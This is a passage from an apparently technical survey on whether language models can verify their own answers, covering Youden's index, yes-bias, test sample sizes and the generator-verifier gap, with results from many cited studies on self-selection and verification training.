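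$$\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big] = \frac{1+J}{2}.$$

This is also the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Gemma's is 0.65.

AUC and calibration measure different things. A score is calibrated if answers rated at 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and rates every answer at 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and its ratings would be useless as a reward.

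### Why raw accuracy misleads

If 70 percent of a model's answers are correct, approving all of them gives a raw accuracy of 70 percent and a $J$ of 0. If the model instead has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6, it correctly accepts $0.7 \times 0.9 = 63$ percent of all its answers and correctly rejects $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12$ percent. Its raw accuracy is then 75 percent, but its $J$ is only 0.3 and its balanced accuracy only 65 percent.

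Choosing a judge by raw accuracy can even lead to the wrong choice. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the harmless responses, for a $J$ of 0.61. The second caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent, for a $J$ of 0.49, yet its raw accuracy was higher, at 90 percent compared with 85.

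A high $J$ can mislead too, if a researcher computes it over many questions. A model might get easy questions right 90 percent of the time and hard ones 10 percent of the time, and accept every answer to an easy question and reject every answer to a hard one. Over equal numbers of both, its TPR is 0.9, its FPR 0.1 and its $J$ 0.8, but it never distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so this judge would give the policy no training signal. Kumaran and colleagues tested one answer per question, so their results don't show how much of Gemma's $J$ comes from spotting wrong answers and how much from recognising hard questions.

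### Yes-bias

Gemma errs mostly by approving wrong answers, a pattern known as yes-bias. This bias is common but not universal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no, and warns that an average can hide this. A judge that approves 95 percent of correct answers and rejects 35 percent of wrong ones has the same balanced accuracy as one that gets 65 percent of each right.

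Bias matters for self-supplied rewards because a lenient threshold can hide information the model has. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a judge's sensitivity from its bias, gives a rough estimate of how much. It assumes that the judge's internal confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, and measures sensitivity as the distance $d'$ between their peaks. Kumaran and colleagues report a $d'$ of 1.67 for Gemma. With a threshold midway between the peaks, that would give a $J$ of about 0.60, twice the $J$ of Gemma's actual verdicts.

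This may be too generous. When Gemma states its confidence as a number, the AUC is 0.74, and under the same assumption no threshold on a score with that AUC gives a $J$ above about 0.35.

Some of the bias is easy to remove. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a method from 2021 that measures a model's bias on a content-free input and then divides it out. If the probability of "yes" is the reward, a bias that adds the same amount to every score needs no such correction, because GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean.

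The size of the bias also depends on where the wrong answers come from. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers it had not written, $d'$ rose to 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question, and the yes-bias shrank. A test with planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a model judges its own mistakes.

### How many answers a test needs

Many tests of self-judgment are too small to distinguish a weak judge from a guesser. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong items as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, and the 95 percent confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 50 percent on 51 items, the interval runs from about 36 to 64 percent. A researcher needs roughly 780 items to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing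 a true score of 55 percent from one of 50 percent.

An estimate of $J$ is noisier still, because it combines two rates and the rarer kind of answer limits its precision. If the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6 evaluated 36 correct answers and 15 incorrect ones, its $J$ of 0.3 would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.09/36 + 0.24/15} \approx 0.14$ and an interval of about 0.03 to 0.57.

Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so sampling eight answers per question provides less information than asking eight times as many questions. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as those that treated each question as independent.

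Researchers also try several prompts and report the best result, which raises the score expected by chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate this increase in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*. The best of ten random guessers on 100 yes-or-no items, for example, scores 57.5 percent on average. In their own experiments, which chose among 200 prompts, more than a fifth of the results that beat ordinary chance did not beat the best of 200 random guessers.

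### Do models judge worse than they generate?

The early evidence compared how well models judge answers with how well they generate them. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowdworkers on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. Each model wrote answers, which people graded, and in a separate test tried to pick the correct one from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat the humans at writing answers but lost to them at picking, and on 7 of those datasets both models did.

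GPT-4's accuracy on a summarisation task depended heavily on the wrong options. It picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were summaries of other documents, but only 19 percent of the time when they contained subtle errors. With five or fewer options, 19 percent is below chance, so GPT-4 must have been drawn to the wrong summaries. It may have preferred their style, since GPT-4 had written them and people had written the right ones. The crowdworkers also often preferred GPT-4's writing to that of humans.

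The paradox holds if a model judges worse than a person who writes equally well, so even a model with a high $J$ could show it. It does not hold for every task. When West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for text under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with given words in given positions, it was often better at checking the constraints than at meeting them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, came closer to the situation in training, because their models judged their own samples. Each model answered a question several times and then chose the answer it judged best. The researchers subtracted the average score of a randomly chosen answer from the average score of the model's choice. A judge with no information would get a difference of zero, so this comparison of judging with generating also tests whether the model judges better than chance.

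One study tested 14 models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice among its own answers was not significantly better than a random one. Llama-2-7B's trivia score fell from 37.1 percent with random choice to 20.2 percent with its own, and the chat version of Llama-2-70B fell from 42.5 to 36.6 percent on GSM8K. The two significant gains, both on trivia, were 3.2 and 2.1 points. Adding more examples to the prompt and having the model write out its reasoning did not reliably help.

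These results rule out a large benefit from choosing, but they are weaker evidence on whether the models can discriminate. Choosing helps only on questions where the samples include both right and wrong answers. If 10 percent of questions have two correct and two incorrect samples, and the four samples agree on all the others, a perfect judge would gain only 5 points. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6 that picks at random among the answers it accepts would gain about 1.3. Many of the stronger models had non-significant gains of about that size, which are compatible with a $J$ well above zero. The large losses of the weaker models are harder to reconcile with such a $J$.

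Jiang and colleagues also looked for a cause. Two older models that had learned to fill in missing text, instead of only predicting the next token, gained up to 6 points from choosing among their own answers. This suggests that next-token training is partly responsible, though the models also differed in their training data. Replacing the wrong samples with ones that were easier to reject, such as numbers a hundred times too large, improved every model's choices on GSM8K. So the models had difficulty at least partly because their own errors were plausible.

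### What later work changed

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, but they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from unrelated models. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after reasoning training, the trained models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise finds that training a model to generate better answers does not make it better at verifying them.

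One reason may be that stronger models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The errors that remain after such a check are the ones the model has trouble detecting.

A model that approves its own errors might be equally lenient toward other models' errors. To test this, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and for differences between datasets and between the models that wrote the answers, all six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors.

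Recent models choose among their own answers better than chance. In Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini answered each of 86 AIME problems eight times. At least one answer was correct on 54.7 percent of the problems, and the model chose a correct one on 41.9 percent of all 86. Jain reports that this recovers 36 percent of the possible gain over a random choice, which implies that a random choice would have scored about 35 percent.

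### A pre-registered test on hard problems

Researchers tested in 2026 whether a small model could recognise good reasoning on problems it could not solve. They wanted to check the basis for "self-teacher" training, in which a model improves by using its own judgment of reasoning chains. This training assumes that a base model, one without instruction training, recognises valid reasoning better than it produces it. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* attributes this assumption to West and colleagues, although their hypothesis suggests the opposite.

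The researchers pre-registered the test, fixing the design and the rule for interpreting the outcome before they saw any results. They used the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51 AIME problems from 2018 to 2023 that the model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. The design had four conditions, and the model failed every sub-criterion. Following their rule, the researchers changed direction and cancelled a planned run on a 7B model.

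The researchers then made 17 further measurements that were not in their plan, on models from 1.5B to 72B parameters. They gave each model either a correct solution or a corrupted copy of it and measured the probability the model assigned to a fixed final answer. This probability should have dropped if the model had noticed the corruption. It hardly changed in any model, and the researchers announced a general ceiling on how well such models can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

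A reviewer noticed that the corrupted solutions still displayed the original final answer. If a correct solution ends in 204, for example, the corrupted copy has a wrong step in the middle but also ends in 204. A model that has to fill in the final box can copy 204 from the text in both cases, whether or not it detected the wrong step. Repeating the measurement on larger models and other families could not reveal this flaw, because every repetition shared it. A corruption too obvious for any reader to miss would have been a useful control, since an unchanged probability there would have shown that the test was at fault.

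In four corrective probes, the researchers changed the visible final answer in the corrupted solutions, asked for an explicit YES or NO, varied the prompt format, and measured the probability the model assigned to each token. The models now responded to the content of the solutions at every size where the researchers could confirm the result. The assigned probability fell at the point of corruption on every problem, and instruction training made the YES-or-NO verdicts about five times as discriminating.

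A later version of the study, *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, covers eleven models and separates two abilities. A model has the first, perception, if its probabilities differ between correct and corrupted solutions. Two of the probes found this difference in every model on every problem. A model has the second, verbalization, if it can express the difference as a verdict. All the Qwen models and all those trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs could do this, but the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 could not. Five minutes of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of YES-or-NO judgments was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to give usable verdicts. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) finds a similar split when one model judges another's answers. The judge's explicit verdict is far less informative than the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens.

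A model may thus fail a verdict test because of how it was asked, so a researcher should try more than one way of asking before concluding that the model cannot judge. But "perception" may be too strong a word for what the probes found. Changing the visible answer introduces a new shortcut, since the probability of 204 may fall merely because 204 no longer appears in the text. A token can also be surprising because it clashes with the line before it, and a model can register that clash without following the argument. The explicit verdict is harder to explain in these ways, provided that the final answer does not reveal the corruption.

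The probes don't change the result of the original experiment, which still fails every sub-criterion. They also used planted errors, which Gemma's results suggest are easier to catch than a model's own. No test of the model's own answers to these 51 problems could have measured $J$, because all 1,024 attempts at each problem were wrong and a TPR requires some correct ones. Even a perfect judge would have had no correct answers to reward. To predict whether self-marking can train a policy, a test has to use problems that the policy sometimes solves, collect several of its own answers to each, and compare the verdicts on answers to the same problem.

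## The gap between generating and verifying

A Youden's index above zero means a model's verdicts carry some information about which of its answers are correct. The generator-verifier gap measures how much using that information raises accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier's scores have filtered or reweighted them, minus the average accuracy before. Any model can act as the verifier, including the one that wrote the answers.

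Song and colleagues give an example with five answers to a question about a babysitter's pay. Three are correct, so accuracy is 60 percent. The verifier accepts two correct answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7 percent, and the gap is 6.7 points.

### How the gap depends on J

Suppose a verifier gives each answer to a prompt a weight $w \ge 0$. Reweighting multiplies the policy's probability of each answer by its weight and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If $u$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then

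$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The gap is positive exactly when the weights correlate with correctness. A yes-or-no verifier has a weight of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct and $q = \text{FPR} + pJ$ the share that the verifier accepts. Correct accepted answers make up $p\,\text{TPR}$ of the total, and $\text{TPR} - q = (1-p)J$, so

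$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{q} - p = \frac{p\,(\text{TPR}-q)}{q} = \frac{p(1-p)J}{q}.$$

The noisy verifier from the earlier example has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4. If the policy is right 30 percent of the time, the gap is $0.21 \times 0.4 / 0.52 \approx 0.16$, so filtering raises accuracy from 30 to about 46 percent.

Rad and colleagues' equation for the average push that training gives a policy also contains the product $p(1-p)J$, with $\sigma$ in the denominator instead of $q$. The product is zero when all or none of the answers to a question are correct, so filtering can't help in those cases either.

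Dividing by $q$ favours strict verifiers. The code experiment of Rad and colleagues included two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3, a strict one that never accepted a wrong program and a lenient one that never rejected a correct one. At the policy's starting accuracy, the formula gives them gaps of 87 and 4.5 points, yet accuracy after training differed by only 1.4 points. A large gap doesn't guarantee fast training because it doesn't measure how many answers survive the filter, and the strict verifier would have accepted fewer than 4 percent of them.

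Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, because a model that is right 99 percent of the time cannot gain more than one point. They divide each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement and average the results. For a yes-or-no verifier and a single prompt, this is

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{1-p} = \frac{pJ}{q} = 1 - \frac{\text{FPR}}{q},$$

which is the share of errors that filtering removes, or 23 percent in the example.

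### Choosing one answer from several

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap differently. A model has a gap if, for some $N$, the answer it picks as the best of $N$ has higher expected quality than a single draw.

The two definitions are closely related. Suppose a yes-or-no verifier picks at random among the answers it accepts, or among all $N$ if it accepts none. Its gain over a single draw is then

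$$\frac{p(1-p)J}{q}\,\big[1-(1-q)^{N-1}\big].$$

This gain has the same sign as Song and colleagues' gap and approaches it as $N$ grows. In the example, the gain is 8.4 points when choosing from two answers and 14.4 when choosing from four, and its limit is 16.2.

Choosing among samples also works for tasks without an answer key. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each compare its own short stories in pairs and pick the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to single randomly sampled stories more than half the time, even when there were only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model. This shows that the small models' judgments partly agree with a larger model's, though GPT-5.2 is an imperfect judge of fiction.

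Some papers describe the opposite gap, with models generating better than they verify. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* starts from such an asymmetry. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that most researchers find that verification is easier, but cites one study in which models were better at writing test oracles (code that decides whether a program behaves correctly) than at recognising correct ones. These findings don't rule out a positive gap in Song and colleagues' sense. A model that solves 90 percent of problems and judges only slightly better than chance generates far better than it verifies, but its $J$ and its gap are still positive.

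### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged them. The researchers compared three ways of judging: the probability of "Correct" as the next token, a written assessment ending in a verdict or a score, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

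On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, filtering by written assessment usually raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Filtering by token probabilities had larger but less reliable effects. Keeping only the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" raised accuracy by 7.4 points for Qwen-1.5 7B but lowered it by 5.6 points for Qwen-1.5 14B.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, since nearly every method gave them a gap of zero or less. They name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but their full results clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. When they kept the answers with the highest token probabilities, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 to 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B gained more than 2. With written assessments, both gained less than one point. These two models seem to have some information about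 correctness that they can't express in a written judgment, like the base models in the previous section, whose probabilities were more informative than their verdicts.

The study's best-known result is that the relative gap grows with pre-training computation. With written scores, it rose with model size in nearly every comparison within a family, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues treat this as a scaling law for self-improvement, but it doesn't show that larger models discriminate better, because the relative gap $1 - \text{FPR}/q$ rises with accuracy even if TPR and FPR stay fixed, since $q$ rises too. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, the gap is 9 percent when a tenth of the answers are correct and 44 percent when four-fifths are. Some of the trend may therefore reflect only that larger models answer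 more questions correctly.

Having one model judge another's answers separates the ability to verify from the ability to generate. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in points, when Qwen-2 models scored each other's answers with written assessments.

| Model that wrote the answers | Its accuracy | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
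| 1.5B | 48.8% | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | 76.4% | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B | 81.7% | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

Larger verifiers help more. Answers from larger models are harder to improve, which Song and colleagues attribute to subtler errors. Stronger models also have less room for improvement, but this explains only part of the difficulty. The 72B verifier achieves about 29 percent of the possible improvement on the 0.5B model's answers and only 12 percent on the 72B model's. If it detected both models' errors equally well, the percentage would have been higher for the more accurate 72B model.

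*Hard2Verify* (2025) finds the same with stronger models and harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual solution steps. All three caught errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two, and Gemini was worst at catching its own errors.

Song and colleagues also tried combining the methods by keeping only answers that passed all of them. For Qwen-2 72B this gave a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. They report that combining useful methods improves on using any one of them alone, but this doesn't hold for every model in their results. Llama-3.1 8B gained 4.3 points from token probabilities alone and 3.0 from all three methods together.

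### What happens when the model trains on its own selection

A model can be fine-tuned on the answers that pass its own filter, then filter new answers and repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7B to 72B parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. Filtering by token probability reduced the gap almost to zero in one round.

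Some of the first-round improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format, not from verification. This is why the 7B and 14B models ended the round more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on.

The models' answers also became less varied. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models lost some correct answers they previously found only occasionally. This loss did not occur when Song and colleagues filtered the 7B model's answers with the answer key instead, but it did occur with Qwen-1.5 72B as the verifier. An imperfect verifier approves some wrong answers, and on some questions the policy settles on one of them.

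As the policy settles on a single answer to each question, $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so $p(1-p)$ in the formula for the gap approaches zero and the process stops. A gap of zero after several rounds may therefore mean that the verifier has few mixed groups left to sort, rather than that it has become worse.

### Factual questions

Checking a fact may require the same knowledge as stating it. Song and colleagues tested this with 3,610 short-answer factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters answered 14 to 41 percent correctly, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gaps in the other model families were also close to zero or negative.

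Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, find a gap between generating and verifying facts at some stages of training. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they asked each model to state each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. With enough training, most became as good at stating the facts as at verifying them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

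After a fact was replaced with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A reward based on such a model's verdicts would treat both answers as correct.

Davidson and colleagues found similar stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a false one 88 percent of the time, which gives a $J$ of 0.68. More reasoning effort did not noticeably improve generation or verification overall.

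To reconcile this with Song and colleagues' result, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier models had already seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. But none of those models answered even half of the questions correctly, so many of the facts can't have been well learned.

Differences between the tests offer a better explanation. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to judge their own errors, which are usually harder to detect. A model that gives the same wrong name every time also has no correct answer to select, even if it would recognise one. For factual questions, Song and colleagues report only token-probability judgments, their less reliable method. Davidson and colleagues show that models can recognise facts they can't state, but they did not test whether models could improve by choosing among their own answers,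 so their result does not show that this ability would provide a useful reward.

### Why an easy check can still be hard for a model

A language model may gain little from checking its own answers, even on a task like Sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving. Solving a general Sudoku is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large grids, but a simple program can check a completed grid quickly. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid and had each model filter its own answers. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent, Llama-3.1 70B's by 5.5 percentage points and Qwen-1.5 72B's by 1.2. No other base model gained as much as one point, and Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B lost slightly, so size alone did not guarantee an improvement.

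These results slightly understate what the other models could do. Most solved only 1 or 2 percent of the puzzles. At an accuracy of 1 percent, even a verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4 has a gap of just under one point. A near-zero gap can therefore mean either that a model checks badly or that almost none of its answers are correct.

Still, most of the models gained on GSM8K, where checking seems to have less of an advantage over solving. Computational complexity doesn't predict this, because it compares the best algorithms for the two tasks as problems grow, and a particular model may not run those algorithms. To check a four-by-four Sudoku grid, a model has to examine four rows, four columns and four blocks, and confirm that the starting digits are unchanged. If it examined each of the twelve groups correctly 95 percent of the time, it would pass only 54 percent of correct grids.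 It might also skip these checks and judge the solution by how plausible it looks.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a stronger version of this argument. If a model answers by approximate retrieval, recalling and adapting material from its training, then the complexity of the task is irrelevant. In the paper's experiments on reasoning and planning, models that criticised and revised their own solutions often did worse than their first guesses. They did well when they could keep guessing until a reliable external program accepted an answer. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) draws the same conclusion about plans.

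Song and colleagues' explanation partly fits this. They suggest that their models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku, though they acknowledge that they thought of this after seeing the results. But language models aren't permanently unable to check Sudoku. In later tests by Lu and colleagues, verification helped most on a group of tasks that included Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that is also hard to solve and easy to check.

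Lu and colleagues also included matrix multiplication. A program can check whether $AB = C$ by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which takes much less work than computing $AB$ again and is very likely to expose an error, although Lu and colleagues describe the task as having no shortcut for checking. Verification helped less here than with the puzzles, and the shortcut could help only if the model used it.

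### Newer models and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For a single question, this equals $p(1-p)J/q$. It is also the improvement a user would get by sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. In tests with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, the measured improvements followed the predicted ones more closely as the number of attempts grew.

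However, verifier gain calculated over a whole dataset can be misleading in the same way as $J$. The judge in the previous section that only separates easy questions from hard ones would have a verifier gain of 40 points, but resampling would not improve the answer to any question. *Mind the Gap* avoids this problem by reweighting the answers to each prompt separately.

The same caution applies to an early result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Answers that a model rated as probably true were substantially more accurate than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Some of that difference may come from the model recognising easy questions.

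Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging their own answers, more from judging those of models in the same family, and most from judging those of other families. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with scale, but they studied older base models, whose answers rarely included checking. Reasoning training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average and reduced what they gained from checking their own work separately.

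The advantage of judging other model families is probably smaller than it looks. When a strong model judges itself, it has to find a strong model's errors, while its cross-family score is an average over many solvers, most of them weaker. The Qwen-2 table above shows that this difference in solver strength alone can increase the gain. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, but those models may also have been similar in strength. The adjusted comparison in *Verification Mirage* is better evidence that models favour their own errors.

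*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, describes a system that generates two proofs of each result with different models and selects one. The selection rule relies on the observation that a model judges its own proofs poorly but another model's competently.

### How much of the possible gain a model recovers

A positive gap can still leave most correct answers unused. *Blind Spots* (2026) measures this with the share of the possible improvement that a verifier recovers:

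$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the chosen answer} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@}k - \text{pass@1}}.$$

On one set of command-line tasks, each verifier chose among 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The large open model GLM-5.2 achieved 65 percent of the possible gain as a verifier, and small models achieved 41 to 45 percent.

In Jain's AIME test, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36 percent by choosing among its own answers and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43 percent, so both gaps are positive. Jain emphasises what the models failed to recover, which was 12.8 points of accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini, and calls this shortfall the self-verification cliff. Majority voting did not eliminate the shortfall.

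Jain argues that the cliff widens as models become more capable, because the better generator of the two had the larger shortfall. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The comparisons with outside verifiers are also small, with only 86 problems. A stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems.

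Jain also describes the cliff as a structural ceiling on self-improvement, but how well a model picks out its correct answers depends partly on how it compares them. In *V1* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B judged its own programs in pairs. On hard coding problems, the program it chose was correct 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for a single attempt.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested whether spending more computation on judging would close the rest of the gap. Their method, SCORPIO, repeatedly divides a model's answers into random groups, has the model score the answers in each group together, and averages each answer's scores. They tested it on 128 answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics, code and puzzles. Accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below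 pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers is correct.

To find out why, they measured how often the model scored a wrong answer at least as high as a correct one. If this happens with probability $m$ for a given pair, then

$$m = m^2 + m(1-m).$$

Buvanesh and colleagues call the first term squared bias and the second variance. Averaging more scores makes the ranking more consistent, so $m$ moves towards 0 or 1 and the variance shrinks. This helps with pairs that the model usually ranks correctly, but it makes the errors more consistent on pairs that the model usually ranks incorrectly. In their experiments, the variance generally kept falling as they used more computation for judging, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91 to 99 percent of the remaining ranking errors.

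## Whether the policy must be able to judge when the reward comes from outside

An external reward can improve a policy that judges its own answers no better than chance, as even a model with only two possible answers shows.

Suppose a model is asked whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, and it outputs "Canberra" with probability $p = 0.2$. When asked whether a given answer is correct, it outputs "yes" 60 percent of the time for either city. Its TPR and FPR are both 0.6, so its $J$ is 0. One parameter, $z$, sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and another, $w$, sets how often the model outputs "yes".

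An answer key now gives Canberra a reward of 1 and Sydney a reward of 0. In the two-answer model of Rad and colleagues, the average push on $z$ is $p(1-p)J/\sigma$, where $J$ is the verifier's. The key is perfect, so $J = 1$, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The push on $w$ is zero, because changing $w$ does not change the probability of either city. With a learning rate of 1, accuracy rises from 20 percent to 27, 37, 49, 61, 72 and 80 percent in six steps. The model's verdict on either city is still yes 60 percent of the time. If those verdicts had set the reward, both cities would have had the same expected advantage, and training would have favored neither.

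The model's probabilities were an even worse guide than its verdicts. At the start, it gave Sydney four times the probability of Canberra, so a reward for confidence would have taught it the wrong city. By the end, training had made its probabilities favor Canberra, but that preference wasn't available to guide the training at the start.

A real language model answers and judges with the same parameters, so training it to do one may also change how well it does the other.

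### Training one ability and measuring the other

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes two ways of training three Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Generation training was ordinary RLVR, which rewarded each answer that matched the key. In verification training, the model still wrote solutions and a program still compared them with the key, but the model was rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. The researchers balanced each batch between right and wrong solutions and dropped problems on which every attempt had failed. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps with groups of eight.

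| Model | Solving, after generation training | Solving, after verification training | Judging, untrained | Judging, after generation training | Judging, after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The solving scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. For the judging scores, each model judged whether solutions written by another model, a 7B Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, were correct.

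The researchers' conclusion that learning to generate does not improve verification holds for the two smaller models, but generation training raised the 7B model's verification accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as verification training did. These are also raw accuracies, so a shift in how often a model answers yes could change them without changing $J$. The 1.5B model provides more direct evidence. The researchers tracked its judgments of its own solutions throughout generation training, and the judgments did not improve even though the solutions did.

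A policy can therefore improve under an answer key while its judgment stays the same, as the update rule allows. This doesn't show that a poor judge learns as fast as a good one, because the researchers did not vary how well the models judged at the start.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found a similar separation inside a model. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints, over which its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. At each checkpoint they planted reasoning mistakes in problems and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect them. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with differences smaller than the uncertainty. This suggests that training didn't need to improve the model's internal representation of errors. It doesn't show that training could have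 worked without one, because an AUC of about 0.8 is well above chance, and the accuracy gain of 3.3 points is also small. The argument that a policy can learn from an outside reward while judging at chance therefore still rests mainly on the mathematics.

In the other direction, learning to verify did improve generation. Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their answers were shorter. The 7B model used an average of 1,152 tokens after verification training and 4,458 after generation training. When the researchers gave both versions partial solutions with planted mistakes, the one trained to verify also recovered more often.

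Training a model to judge answers is therefore one way to improve the answers it gives, but it isn't required, because generation training reached similar scores without it. The reward for judging also came from outside the model, since its verdicts were checked against an answer key.

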